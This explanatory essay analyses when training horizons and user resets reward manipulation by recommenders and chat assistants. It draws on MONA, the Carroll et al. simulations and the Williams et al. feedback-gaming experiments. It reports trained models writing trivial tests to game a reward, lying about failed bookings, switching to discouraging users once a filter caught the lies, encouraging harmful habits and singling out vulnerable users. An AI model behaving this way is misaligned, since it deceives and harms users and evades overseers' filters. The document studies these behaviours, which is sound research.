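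Approval can fix this if the overseer sees the value of the lesson. In the Camera Dropbox experiment, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all without approval, and to do it well when the researchers added random noise to the approval. The agent also can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have learned it, because nobody would have approved it in advance.

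The MONA researchers accept that their method will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they argue that some of the lost reward was never worth having. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for writing tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate, thorough set. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

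They also show that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the forecast used to train it is based on how that expert does the task. A developer who needs better performance can lengthen the horizon to a few steps and accept some risk of cheating. But a longer horizon can also hurt performance. In an example they construct, looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead loses 91. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, except where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. They proposed it mainly for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

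Delayed harm is a more awkward problem for an assistant like Nora's, because myopic training leaves out whatever happens after an answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for people's well-being, points out that rewards for single turns favour staying agreeable and keeping the conversation going. In one case it describes, a user under growing stress asked a chatbot for sanity checks, but the requests became part of the story in the conversation, which continued. A longer horizon would not necessarily have helped. According to *Position*, well-being changes slowly and is hard to measure, so training drifts toward plentiful signals such as engagement.

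A defender of MONA can answer that the overseer's approval should account for delayed harm. An overseer who expects Nora to neglect her savings can mark the reassurance down on the day she receives it, without waiting for the harm to appear or relying on her later ratings. This works only for harms the overseer anticipates. If the overseer believes that a little reassurance does people good, they will approve the answer, and its score will stay the same whatever later happens to Nora's savings.

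## The case that lasting preference change makes manipulation pay

A real video site doesn't reset its users between visits, and many of them return every day, so part of the change that Monday's recommendations made to a person's tastes remains on Tuesday. Companies also earn more when people keep returning, which gives them a reason to credit a recommender for more than the next click. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward training recommenders with reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. In such a system, the retention of induced change and the credit horizon can both be well above zero, so the recommender can get more reward by changing users' preferences.

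Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. For example, a site may have thousands of videos about one hobby and a dozen about another. People with strong tastes also tend to engage more than people with mild ones, and people who choose predictably are easier to please. Suppose a site gets five clicks a day from someone with broad interests and eight from someone absorbed in a single subject. A recommender that gives up a few clicks this week to narrow a person's interests then gets three more a day for as long as the narrowing lasts. Training can produce this strategy even if the recommender has no concept of manipulation, because the way people's tastes respond to a feed is another pattern it can learn.

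### A simulated feed

Carroll and colleagues tested this argument on simulated users, whose preferences a researcher can read directly. They represented each user's preference and each item of content as directions on a circle divided into 36 ten-degree slices. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At each step, the recommender offers one of six mixes of content and the user picks an item, usually one that is common in the mix and close to their preference.

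Users in some parts of the circle choose more consistently than others, and a recommender can get more engagement from consistent choosers. Consistency is highest at 270 degrees, with a weaker peak at 80 degrees. The simulated users started around 130 degrees, and when given random recommendations, most drifted toward the nearer peak at 80.

The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and others in which people choose convenient preferences. A user expects future feeds to look like the most common items in the current one. The user then adopts a new preference, with some randomness, by weighing how much they would enjoy such a feed with that preference against how well it would suit their existing preference. If the feed is full of cooking videos, liking cooking a little more will make next week's feed more enjoyable. The existing preference gets nine tenths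 of the weight, which slows the change.

This rule contains no forgetting. Once a user's preference has moved from 130 degrees to 200, the new preference resists further change, and nothing pulls it back toward 130. A different feed could move it again, but time away from the site could not, because every step in the model includes a feed.

The researchers trained two recommenders with the same algorithm and the same information about users. The myopic one counted only engagement in the current step, while the long-horizon one also counted later engagement, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. They then trained a version of each with a penalty for changing people. The table gives average total scores over ten-step runs, out of a possible 10. Each row uses a different set of preferences to score the items people chose.

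| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The person's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by driving users away from their initial preferences and gathering them in one region of the circle. By the end, users were happily engaging with items that, on the whole, they would have been indifferent to at the start. They would have mildly disliked those items if they had received random recommendations instead.

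The two recommenders faced the same users, so the difference between them comes from the credit horizon. The myopic recommender got no credit for changing people and offered what worked best at each step. It still moved them in the same direction, though less far, so long-horizon credit strengthened an influence that was already there. The myopic recommender's score falls from 5.71 to 1.99 when scored by users' initial preferences.

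The researchers varied the credit horizon but not retention, so the experiment does not test the other half of the argument. If users drifted partway back to 130 degrees between steps, the long-horizon recommender would presumably gain less from moving them. How quickly the gain would shrink as the drift increased is unknown.

Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. They included the region of predictable users at 270 degrees to make moving people worthwhile. The result shows that ordinary training can find a strategy of this kind when one is available, and here the training took less than half an hour on a laptop. It doesn't show how often such strategies are available on real sites, and the researchers noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative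 influence recommenders have in practice.

### Charging the system for the change

The penalty in the table is meant to remove the gain from changing people without shortening the horizon or making anyone forget. It starts from "safe shifts", preference changes that the designer has some reason to trust. In one of the two that the researchers used, people keep their initial preferences. In the other, their preferences develop as they would with a random recommender, which roughly stands in for having no recommender.

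For each item a person chooses, the system loses reward if the person's engagement is higher than it would have been under a safe shift. With the equal weights that the researchers used, this penalty is equivalent to rewarding the system with the sum of three scores: the item's value to the person as they are now, as they were before, and as they would otherwise have become. If an item is worth 0.9 to the person as they are now but −0.2 to each of the other two, the system gets 0.5. If an item is worth 0.6 to all three, it gets 1.8. In the payoff formula, the penalty reduces g, the reward that an induced change adds later.

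The penalty worked well in the simulation. It raised the long-horizon recommender's score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21, and its score by undisturbed preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this drop slight, but it is nearly 30% and leaves the penalized system with less engagement than even the myopic one. A company that depends on engagement would need a reason to accept that. The total of the three scores exaggerates the improvement, since training maximized that total for the penalized system but only engagement for the unpenalized one.

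A real developer would also have to estimate preferences that nobody can observe. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories containing only feeds and choices, and assumed they knew how preferences translate into choices. They used this network in place of users during training and tested the resulting systems on the original simulated users. The penalized system scored 15.52 in total, almost as much as when it trained on those users directly.

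The network was less reliable as a detector. It estimated that the unpenalized long-horizon system scored 2.05 by undisturbed preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still correctly ranked the penalized system higher, but a developer who looked only at the first estimate would have concluded that the feed suited people's undisturbed tastes when it went against them.

The penalty also applies to changes that nobody would object to. If a feed gets someone interested in the piano, their preferences move away from both their initial ones and those they would have drifted to, so the system incurs the penalty. Carroll and colleagues intend this caution, since they flag any shift that they have not listed as safe. They also warn against a recommender that works to keep people's preferences fixed, which would result from maximizing the score by initial preferences alone.

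### Whose judgment the reward counts

Carroll and colleagues generalized the argument in the 2024 paper that contains the story of Alice and her diet. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a single fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has one reward function for each state of mind the person could be in. The system's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as the situation, so the same action may be worth −100 to the person today and +100 next month.

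Someone then has to decide which of a person's states of mind to use when judging each action. A recommender that learns from clicks uses the current one by default, because people click according to how they feel at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the sum of such judgments the real-time reward. When a system changes a person's state of mind, this reward includes no penalty for the change itself, and the change can raise the score of every later action.

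One of their examples shows this effect without any real improvement in service. A person gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for an attempt to influence them. The attempt puts them in a more generous mood for the next step, when doing nothing earns 25 and another attempt earns 20. Doing nothing lets the generous mood lapse. In either mood, the person prefers being left alone by 5 points. A system that maximizes real-time reward influences them at every step except the last, because each attempt gives up 5 points and adds 20 to the next step.

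The generous mood in this example is short-lived, since the system has to renew it at every step. Even if it sometimes wore off before the next step, the attempt would still be worthwhile as long as the mood lasted until then more than a quarter of the time.

The incentive to manipulate can remain even when only the person's initial self judges the outcome. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while his new self rates this −10 at every step. They also describe Charlie, who confides in a therapy chatbot trained on his initial views. If those views endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he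 may want to stay as he is. The same problem could affect the penalty in the recommender simulation, since one of its three scores is based on initial preferences.

### What the theorem needs

Carroll and colleagues prove that an irreversible change is rewarded when the horizon is long enough. Their short proof uses a policy that gets as quickly as possible to a situation where it can influence the person, does so, and then does whatever gets the most reward from the changed person. As the horizon grows, any early losses matter less to the policy's average reward, which approaches what the changed person gives.

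The theorem assumes that this average is higher, by more than some fixed margin, than that of every policy that leaves the person alone. If the margin is 0.1 points a step, the policy gains 100 points on those policies every thousand steps and eventually makes up any initial loss. The theorem also assumes finitely many situations and actions, so there are only finitely many policies to beat, and some horizon is long enough to beat them all. The theorem does not give its length. With an initial loss of 100 points and a gain of 0.1 a step, it would be about a thousand steps, which could take years for someone who visits once a day.

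The proof assumes that the person cannot change back. If they can, a similar proof works only when the later gains also make up for what is lost by renewing the change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the 2024 paper's main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. In his ordinary state of mind, Bob scores this content at −100. Seeing it converts him, and he then scores it at +100. If the recommender stops showing it, he scores the change at −100 and returns to his ordinary state of mind.

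The reward for leaving the ordinary Bob alone is 10, judging by a second example in the appendix that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical to Bob's. In it, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but once she has energy, she wants more.

Over a single step, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20. Over three, they are 100 and 30. Influencing him therefore earns the higher total over three or more steps, and each further step adds 90 to the difference.

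Bob doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions because he can change back. His conversion is complete while the recommender keeps reinforcing it and disappears as soon as the recommender stops. The example doesn't allow for Bob changing back on his own, perhaps after talking to his sister between visits.

That possibility isn't in the paper, but it is easy to add. Suppose a converted Bob stays converted from one step to the next with probability ρ. If he changes back, the recommender leaves him alone from then on and earns 10 points a step. Converting him therefore loses 110 points initially compared with leaving him alone, and gains 90 at each later step at which he is still converted. The table gives the expected advantage of converting him over leaving him alone.

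| Retention (ρ) | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 70 | 250 | 700 |
| 0.8 | −38 | about 20 | about 102 | about 202 |
| 0.6 | −56 | about −24 | about 8 | about 24 |
| 0.5 | −65 | about −42 | about −26 | about −20 |

With ρ = 0.6, conversion first becomes worthwhile at a horizon of five steps rather than three, and even at ten steps it is worth only 24 points instead of 700. With ρ at 0.55 or below, it is never worthwhile. These figures depend on the reward for leaving Bob alone. If that reward were 0 instead of 10, conversion at ρ = 0.6 would first become worthwhile at four steps, and the cutoff for ρ would be 0.5.

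This calculation also assumes that the recommender can detect when Bob has changed back. Suppose it can't, so it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, converting him again whenever he has lapsed. With ρ = 0.6, each later step earns +100 60% of the time and −100 otherwise, for an average of 20. That is only 10 more than leaving him alone, so the recommender needs a horizon of 13 steps to more than recover the initial 110. The cutoff for ρ stays at 0.55. Uncertainty about the person's state of mind can therefore greatly lengthen the horizon needed for manipulation to earn more than leaving him alone, but manipulation still earns more if the horizon is long enough.

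Carroll and colleagues reject the objection that the recommender ought to convert Bob because he ends up with more of what he wants. They answer that this treats a point from the ordinary Bob as equal to a point from the converted one, which nothing in the example justifies. The ordinary Bob could protect himself by assigning a score of −100 to every step he would spend converted, which would remove the incentive to convert him at any horizon. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. A system that learns from clicks avoids the dispute by following Bob's current preferences, since those determine what he clicks.

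Diana's case makes the objection harder to dismiss, because the numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would be glad of a trainer who got them moving. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to tell from the reward figures alone which influence is acceptable. They propose a cautious standard under which a system may influence people only if, in every state of mind they could reach, they would accept the result over the system doing nothing. In both examples, that standard permits only doing nothing.

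### How preferences move in other models

The example assumes that Bob converts in one step, but other researchers have started from a particular account of how content changes people. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, summarizes an experiment by Evans and Kasirzadeh on what they call user tampering. They drew on a 2018 study by Bail and others, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. When Evans and Kasirzadeh built this effect into a simulation, a simple learning algorithm learned to tamper with its users' preferences. Given this effect, a recommender could show someone an article from the other side and lose a click, but make the reader more partisan and more predictable. The recommender gains overall only if the hardened opinion outlasts the next few recommendations.

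Sparr's own simulation, for a master's thesis, goes further by giving recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation, so it concerns what a company or government could do deliberately. Sparr does not claim that anyone is doing this or that current systems could do it.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyze a model simple enough to solve exactly. It also treats tastes and items as directions, and a rating is again the cosine of the angle between them. After someone consumes an item they like, their taste moves toward it, and after an item they dislike, it moves away. If p is the person's taste and q the item, the new taste points in the direction of

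p + η(p·q)q

where p·q is the rating and η is the person's sensitivity. Nothing in this rule refers back to where the person started, so an induced change stays until other content undoes it.

Suppose a recommender keeps showing someone the same item. If they like it at least slightly at first, their taste converges on it. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between their taste and the item by 1 + η. With η = 0.5 and a starting angle of 80 degrees, the first rating is 0.17 out of 1, but the rating rises to 0.80 after five showings and above 0.99 after ten. However long this continues, the total rating is about 3.4 points lower than it would have been with a perfect match from the start.

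Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximizing ratings in this model is almost trivial, since any item on the right side of a person's taste will do. In the simulated feed, by contrast, certain preferences were worth more than others, and a recommender needed a long horizon to take full advantage of them. Here every taste can yield a perfect rating, so the system gains little by steering people toward a particular one. A myopic recommender that always shows the closest item will keep showing the same one, and the person will come to love it. This change raises ratings, but the recommender doesn't need credit for long-term results to produce it. Across many users, it leads to what Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse, in which people with different tastes near the same item lose their differences.

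The model has two versions. In one, a person's sensitivity to recommendations stays the same for life. In the other, it falls with each recommendation, so taste behaves somewhat like an average of everything the person has consumed. The two versions differ in how hard it is for a new recommender to undo an earlier one's influence by pulling the person toward a different item they also like. With η = 1 and fixed sensitivity, the new recommender needs four showings to cut the tangent of the angle between the person's taste and the new item to a tenth of its value. If sensitivity is inversely proportional to the number of items seen, it needs 90 showings after the first nine recommendations and 900 after the first 99. Early influence is very durable in this second version, and a system with a long credit horizon would have most to gain from a person's first visits.

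Because ratings are so easy to maximize, Dean and Morgenstern propose that the recommender instead aim to leave people's tastes where they were. It can do this by choosing at random among several items around the person's taste, with odds set so that their pulls balance. The person's taste then stays close to its starting point, and the total shortfall grows only logarithmically over time. Always showing the closest available item would gradually pull the person toward that item. The method needs a sufficiently varied catalogue, a good estimate of the person's initial taste, and a person whose sensitivity to new items declines over time. If sensitivity stays fixed, each new item keeps shifting the person's taste.

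Carroll and colleagues describe a model in which past influence fades much faster, based on a cooking game called Overcooked. A person and a robot make soup together by putting three onions in a pot and then fetching a plate. Doing a job makes the person like it more. The person's liking for onions runs from 0 to 1. Each onion delivery moves it halfway to 1, and each plate delivery moves it halfway to 0, so three plate deliveries in a row lower it from 1 to one eighth.

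A robot that maximizes the person's real-time reward has an incentive to make them prefer onions, because every soup takes three onions and only one plate. It could do this by standing in front of the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions. But the gain is small. A soup is worth 25 points, and a person who loves onions gets at most 2 points more from each soup than a person who loves plates. If the pair made one fewer soup because the robot blocked the plates, they would have to make about 13 more to make up for it. The person would have to keep preferring onions the whole time, and a few trips for plates would be enough to undo that preference.

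In the models of drifting tastes, the kitchen and Bernheim's chosen preferences, people lose an induced change only when some new experience replaces it. A person who went away for a month and had no new experiences would come back with the same preferences. A recommender chooses much of what people experience next, so it has considerable control over how long a change lasts. It can preserve a change by not showing anything that would undo it.

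Boredom has the opposite effect. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of overly similar recommendations, and note that their model leaves this out. If people liked an item a little less with each repetition, ratings would fall for a recommender that had narrowed someone's taste to a single subject, even if that person never returned to their old interests.

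## The case that manipulation pays within one interaction

Nora rates the reassuring answer after reading it on Sunday, when the reassurance has already had a few minutes to affect her. If the effect is strong enough, she immediately gives the thin review an eight, and the assistant is a point ahead before any reset or credit boundary. Researchers who rely on resets and researchers who worry about lasting change both expect the reassuring answer to lose a point that Sunday.

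In the earlier formula, c was the net loss in the interaction where the system manipulates. That loss has two parts. Let c now stand for the reward that the poorer work would lose if the person were unmoved, and let b stand for the reward that the influence adds before the boundary. Then

V = b − c + g·[γρ + (γρ)² + … + (γρ)ᴺ]

Without the reassurance, Nora might give the thin review a four, three points less than the good one. If the reassurance adds two points, she gives it a six, as in the earlier calculations. If it adds four, she gives it an eight, one more than the good review. A full reset or myopic training removes the bracketed term but leaves b − c, so manipulation still earns a higher score than the good review whenever b exceeds c, however quickly Nora recovers afterwards.

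### Conversations of one or two turns

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat assistants under almost these conditions. Each conversation began with a new description of a simulated user and lasted one or two turns, so nothing could carry over to the next.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from separate examples of good and bad answers, such as replies rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, a language model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings over each conversation and treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the assistant on the replies in both groups, then began the next round with the updated assistant. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct,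 a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

The four environments differ in how long the assistant's influence has to last for the rating to reward it.

| Environment | Turns | What the assistant learned to do | How long the influence must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Encourage harmful habits | Not at all |
| Political-questions | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | Not at all |
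| Booking-assistance | 2 | Hide failed bookings, or talk the user out of booking | Until the user rates the reply |
| Action-advice | 2 | Nudge undecided users toward a harmful act | One turn |

In therapy-talk, the user already wants permission to drink, gamble or steal and rates the assistant highly for giving it, so the assistant doesn't have to change the user at all to earn the rating. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, writes that she is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant calls this borrowing and tells her it is proud of her.

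In booking-assistance, the assistant tries to book a flight or a table, but its booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tend to give poor ratings when told about the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. The user has to believe the lie only until they rate the interaction.

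Action-advice is the one environment where the assistant benefits from an effect on a later turn. The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. After the assistant's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their rating of the next reply. Suppose encouragement raises the chance of going ahead from 30% to 80%, and users who go ahead rate the next reply three points higher. Encouragement then adds 1.5 points to the second rating on average, so it raises the total of the two ratings if it lowers the first by less than 1.5 points.

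Training that credited each reply only with its own rating, as MONA does with its step-by-step rewards, should therefore remove the incentive to manipulate in action-advice. It would make no difference in therapy-talk, where the harmful reply and its reward come in the same turn.

The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because new behaviour could emerge only through random sampling, and the original model almost always behaved well outside some action-advice conversations. Problematic behaviour also rose significantly in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

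Some of this may not count as manipulation. Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. A supporter of resets could fairly say that they were never meant to stop an assistant from pandering to wishes users already have. That defence doesn't cover the false booking, where the assistant earns its rating by making the user believe something false.

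### When only a few users are vulnerable

Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling. The researchers therefore divided the therapy-talk users into those who rewarded harmful encouragement and those who did not, and gave the assistant background notes that hinted at which group each user was in. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

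An assistant has much more incentive to manipulate if it can tell which users are vulnerable. Suppose harmful encouragement gains G points from a vulnerable user and loses L from anyone else, and a share p of users is vulnerable. An assistant that can't tell them apart gains on average only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. If 2% of users are vulnerable, G would have to be more than 49 times L. An assistant that can tell them apart can target only the vulnerable users and avoid the losses, so it has an incentive at any p above zero. A small p mainly means that the assistant has fewer examples to learn from.

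The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In another test with equal numbers of both groups, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to exploit this difference faster than it had with notes about character. When both groups had identical initial descriptions, the assistant could tell them apart only by talking to them, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

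Resetting the person does not erase such clues if the assistant keeps notes. Even if Nora arrived every Sunday with her old standard fully restored, the assistant would still know from its notes that she responds well to reassurance, and could act on that.

### Filters and safety data

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tested four versions of this filter: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

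In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Users would soon have discovered the lie at the airport, while a discouraging remark about the weather is much harder to object to. The MONA paper compares this pattern to a weak antibiotic. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter detected most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned consistently harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

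Ordinary safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity did little to reveal the problem. The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of therapy-talk users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Mixing in safety data improved some scores without removing the behaviour, so a developer relying on the tests could have concluded that the problem was fixed.

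### How far the simulation reaches

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in action-advice a harmful choice leads to a good experience, which they call unrealistic. They did not test real users, which would have been expensive and, for topics like these, ethically difficult. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and do not estimate how common it would be. Their main defence is the 2% result. If targeting works on so few people, the simulated ratings need to resemble only a small minority of real ones.

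That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the incentive exists. It is less informative about how large the incentive is, because b could be much smaller for real people than for a language model playing a gullible patient.

The experiments also do not show how much harm a short horizon prevents. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of one or two. The researchers blame unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve. Another possible reading is that short conversations already contain most of the danger.

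El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, shortened the interaction further. Their models wrote two versions of a single sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and simulated readers with 20 different personas chose between them. Training favoured the version that most readers chose. No reader returned, so retention and the credit horizon were both zero.

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou report, although they had told the models to stay truthful. The best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in social media posts by Qwen, one of the two models, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. For Llama, the other model, that rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

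The link between harm and reward is also weaker than the title suggests. Under one training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches with false or misleading claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate against the untrained model rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Those claims may be a side effect of learning to write like an advertisement. Real people chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the test doesn't show that misleading claims were the reason.

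### Clickbait and the cost of forgetting tomorrow

Shortening the horizon does not remove the incentive to manipulate in these experiments. In the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues, it creates that incentive, because a myopic recommender ignores the reader's later disillusionment.

In an invented example, a trusting reader gives an ordinary article 5 points and clickbait 6, while a disillusioned reader gives them 2 and 3. Clickbait scores one point higher on any given visit, so a myopic recommender always offers it. Over ten visits it gets 6 points once and then, because the reader is now disillusioned, 3 points nine times, for a total of 33. Ordinary articles would have scored 50, so the recommender's short horizon lowers its own score as well as harming the reader.

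A system that always plans two visits ahead compares 6 + 3 for using clickbait now with 5 + 6 for offering the ordinary article now and clickbait next time. It offers the ordinary article, but on the next visit it plans afresh and puts the clickbait off again. But in an episode with a fixed end, the best policy uses clickbait on the last visit, because there are no later visits for distrust to affect.

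Retention makes clickbait less valuable here, the opposite of its effect on manipulation in Nora's case. If readers forgive between visits and only a share ρ of their distrust survives, clickbait now is worth 12 − 3ρ over two visits, against 11 for waiting. Clickbait is the better choice if ρ is below one third. A full reset wipes out distrust as well as persuasion, so it makes clickbait worthwhile on every visit at any horizon.

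Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon helps only if the reward reflects the later harm. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on whole conversations with a simulated user. A reward model, which is a program that predicts how much people would like a reply, scored each reply in context. The trained model still exploited some of the weaknesses in the scoring that it had exploited when trained on single replies, for example by stacking several questions in one message. Adding turns doesn't discourage a tiresome habit if the reward model doesn't mark it down in the later turns.

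### Rating the whole conversation at its end

A single rating at the end of a conversation has the same weakness as Nora's December scores, because the person gives it after the conversation has changed them. Carroll and colleagues call this objective the final reward and describe it as carte blanche for influence.

In their example, a recommender can convert Bob to conspiracy theories. When Bob judged each step as it came, converting him scored higher than leaving him alone only over three or more steps. If he judges after watching, he is already converted and gives a conspiracy video +100, compared with 10 for being left alone. Conversion then scores 90 points more than leaving him alone after one step, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. The total leaves out the unconverted Bob's objection, which was the only thing that counted against converting him.

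Bob's new views have to last only until he gives the rating, so how strongly he holds them next week doesn't matter to this calculation. If influence fades during a long conversation, the assistant gains most by influencing him near the end. A reassurance that loses a tenth of its remaining strength each turn has about 12% left after twenty turns, while one given just before the rating has nearly all of it.

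According to Carroll and colleagues, the standard way of training chat assistants on human preferences resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them. An answer can therefore win by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information, even if training covers only one reply.

Training on whole conversations does not have to depend on the user's opinion, though. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a method that generates complete conversations with a simulated user and uses task rewards to assign credit to each of the assistant's replies. If the reward depends on whether a flight was booked, a false confirmation gets no reward. But the method also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes for the assistant, and those reactions could reflect the assistant's influence. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models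 with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes subtracting a penalty for deception at the end of the conversation, which lowers b directly, but only for deception that the measure detects.

### Ratings from real users

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of user ratings going wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In terms of the formula, the update reduced the existing penalty for flattery and added a reward for being agreeable.

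The same kind of approval also helped the update pass its final checks. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Two days after completing the release, it started changing the model's instructions in response to what it had seen. It also found that the assistant's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

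This history fits the idea that pleasing people is rewarded within one interaction. But we can't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published an experiment that removes only the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a delusion or write every message a user sends to a romantic interest. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average.

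The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who showed regret for acting on the assistant's words or adopting its judgments gave much lower ratings than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher-than-average ratings. Regret can discourage manipulation if it surfaces before the rating, but users who have been successfully deceived don't feel it.

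These correlations don't show that Anthropic's training taught the assistant to do any of this. Users often asked for the validation they received, and people who seek validation may rate generously. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was also rare, appearing in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. That is far below the 2% in the therapy-talk experiment, and no one has shown that training would teach a model to identify and exploit so small a group.

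Replacing the user with a program does not reliably solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will choose. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for distortion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers the general explanation that flaws in human feedback lead models to put agreement ahead of correctness.

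### What a boundary still prevents

Someone can accept all this and still support resets. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any choice of horizon removes every incentive to manipulate, but they agree that a short one rules out some kinds of influence. If a manipulation takes six steps, a system trained on five-step episodes can't complete it during training, so it can't learn that the manipulation is rewarded.

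A boundary also limits how much a system can give up for later gains. Nora gives a good review seven out of ten, so no tactic can raise her rating by more than three points. Suppose the assistant could make her dependent on it by spending five Sundays turning her against the frank friend who keeps correcting it, losing two points each time. If the change lasted and training used a long horizon, later gains could outweigh the ten lost points. If training judges each Sunday alone, the assistant only loses points. The boundary therefore removes the incentive for slow campaigns like this one, but not for flattery and convenient lies, which can raise a rating the same day.

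However, the boundary may not make manipulation less frequent. Take the case where reassurance gains one point immediately and two points on every later Sunday while the effect lasts. If it lasts all year, the assistant reassures Nora once and gains 103 points over 52 Sundays. If she resets every week, the assistant gains only 52 points and has to reassure her every Sunday.

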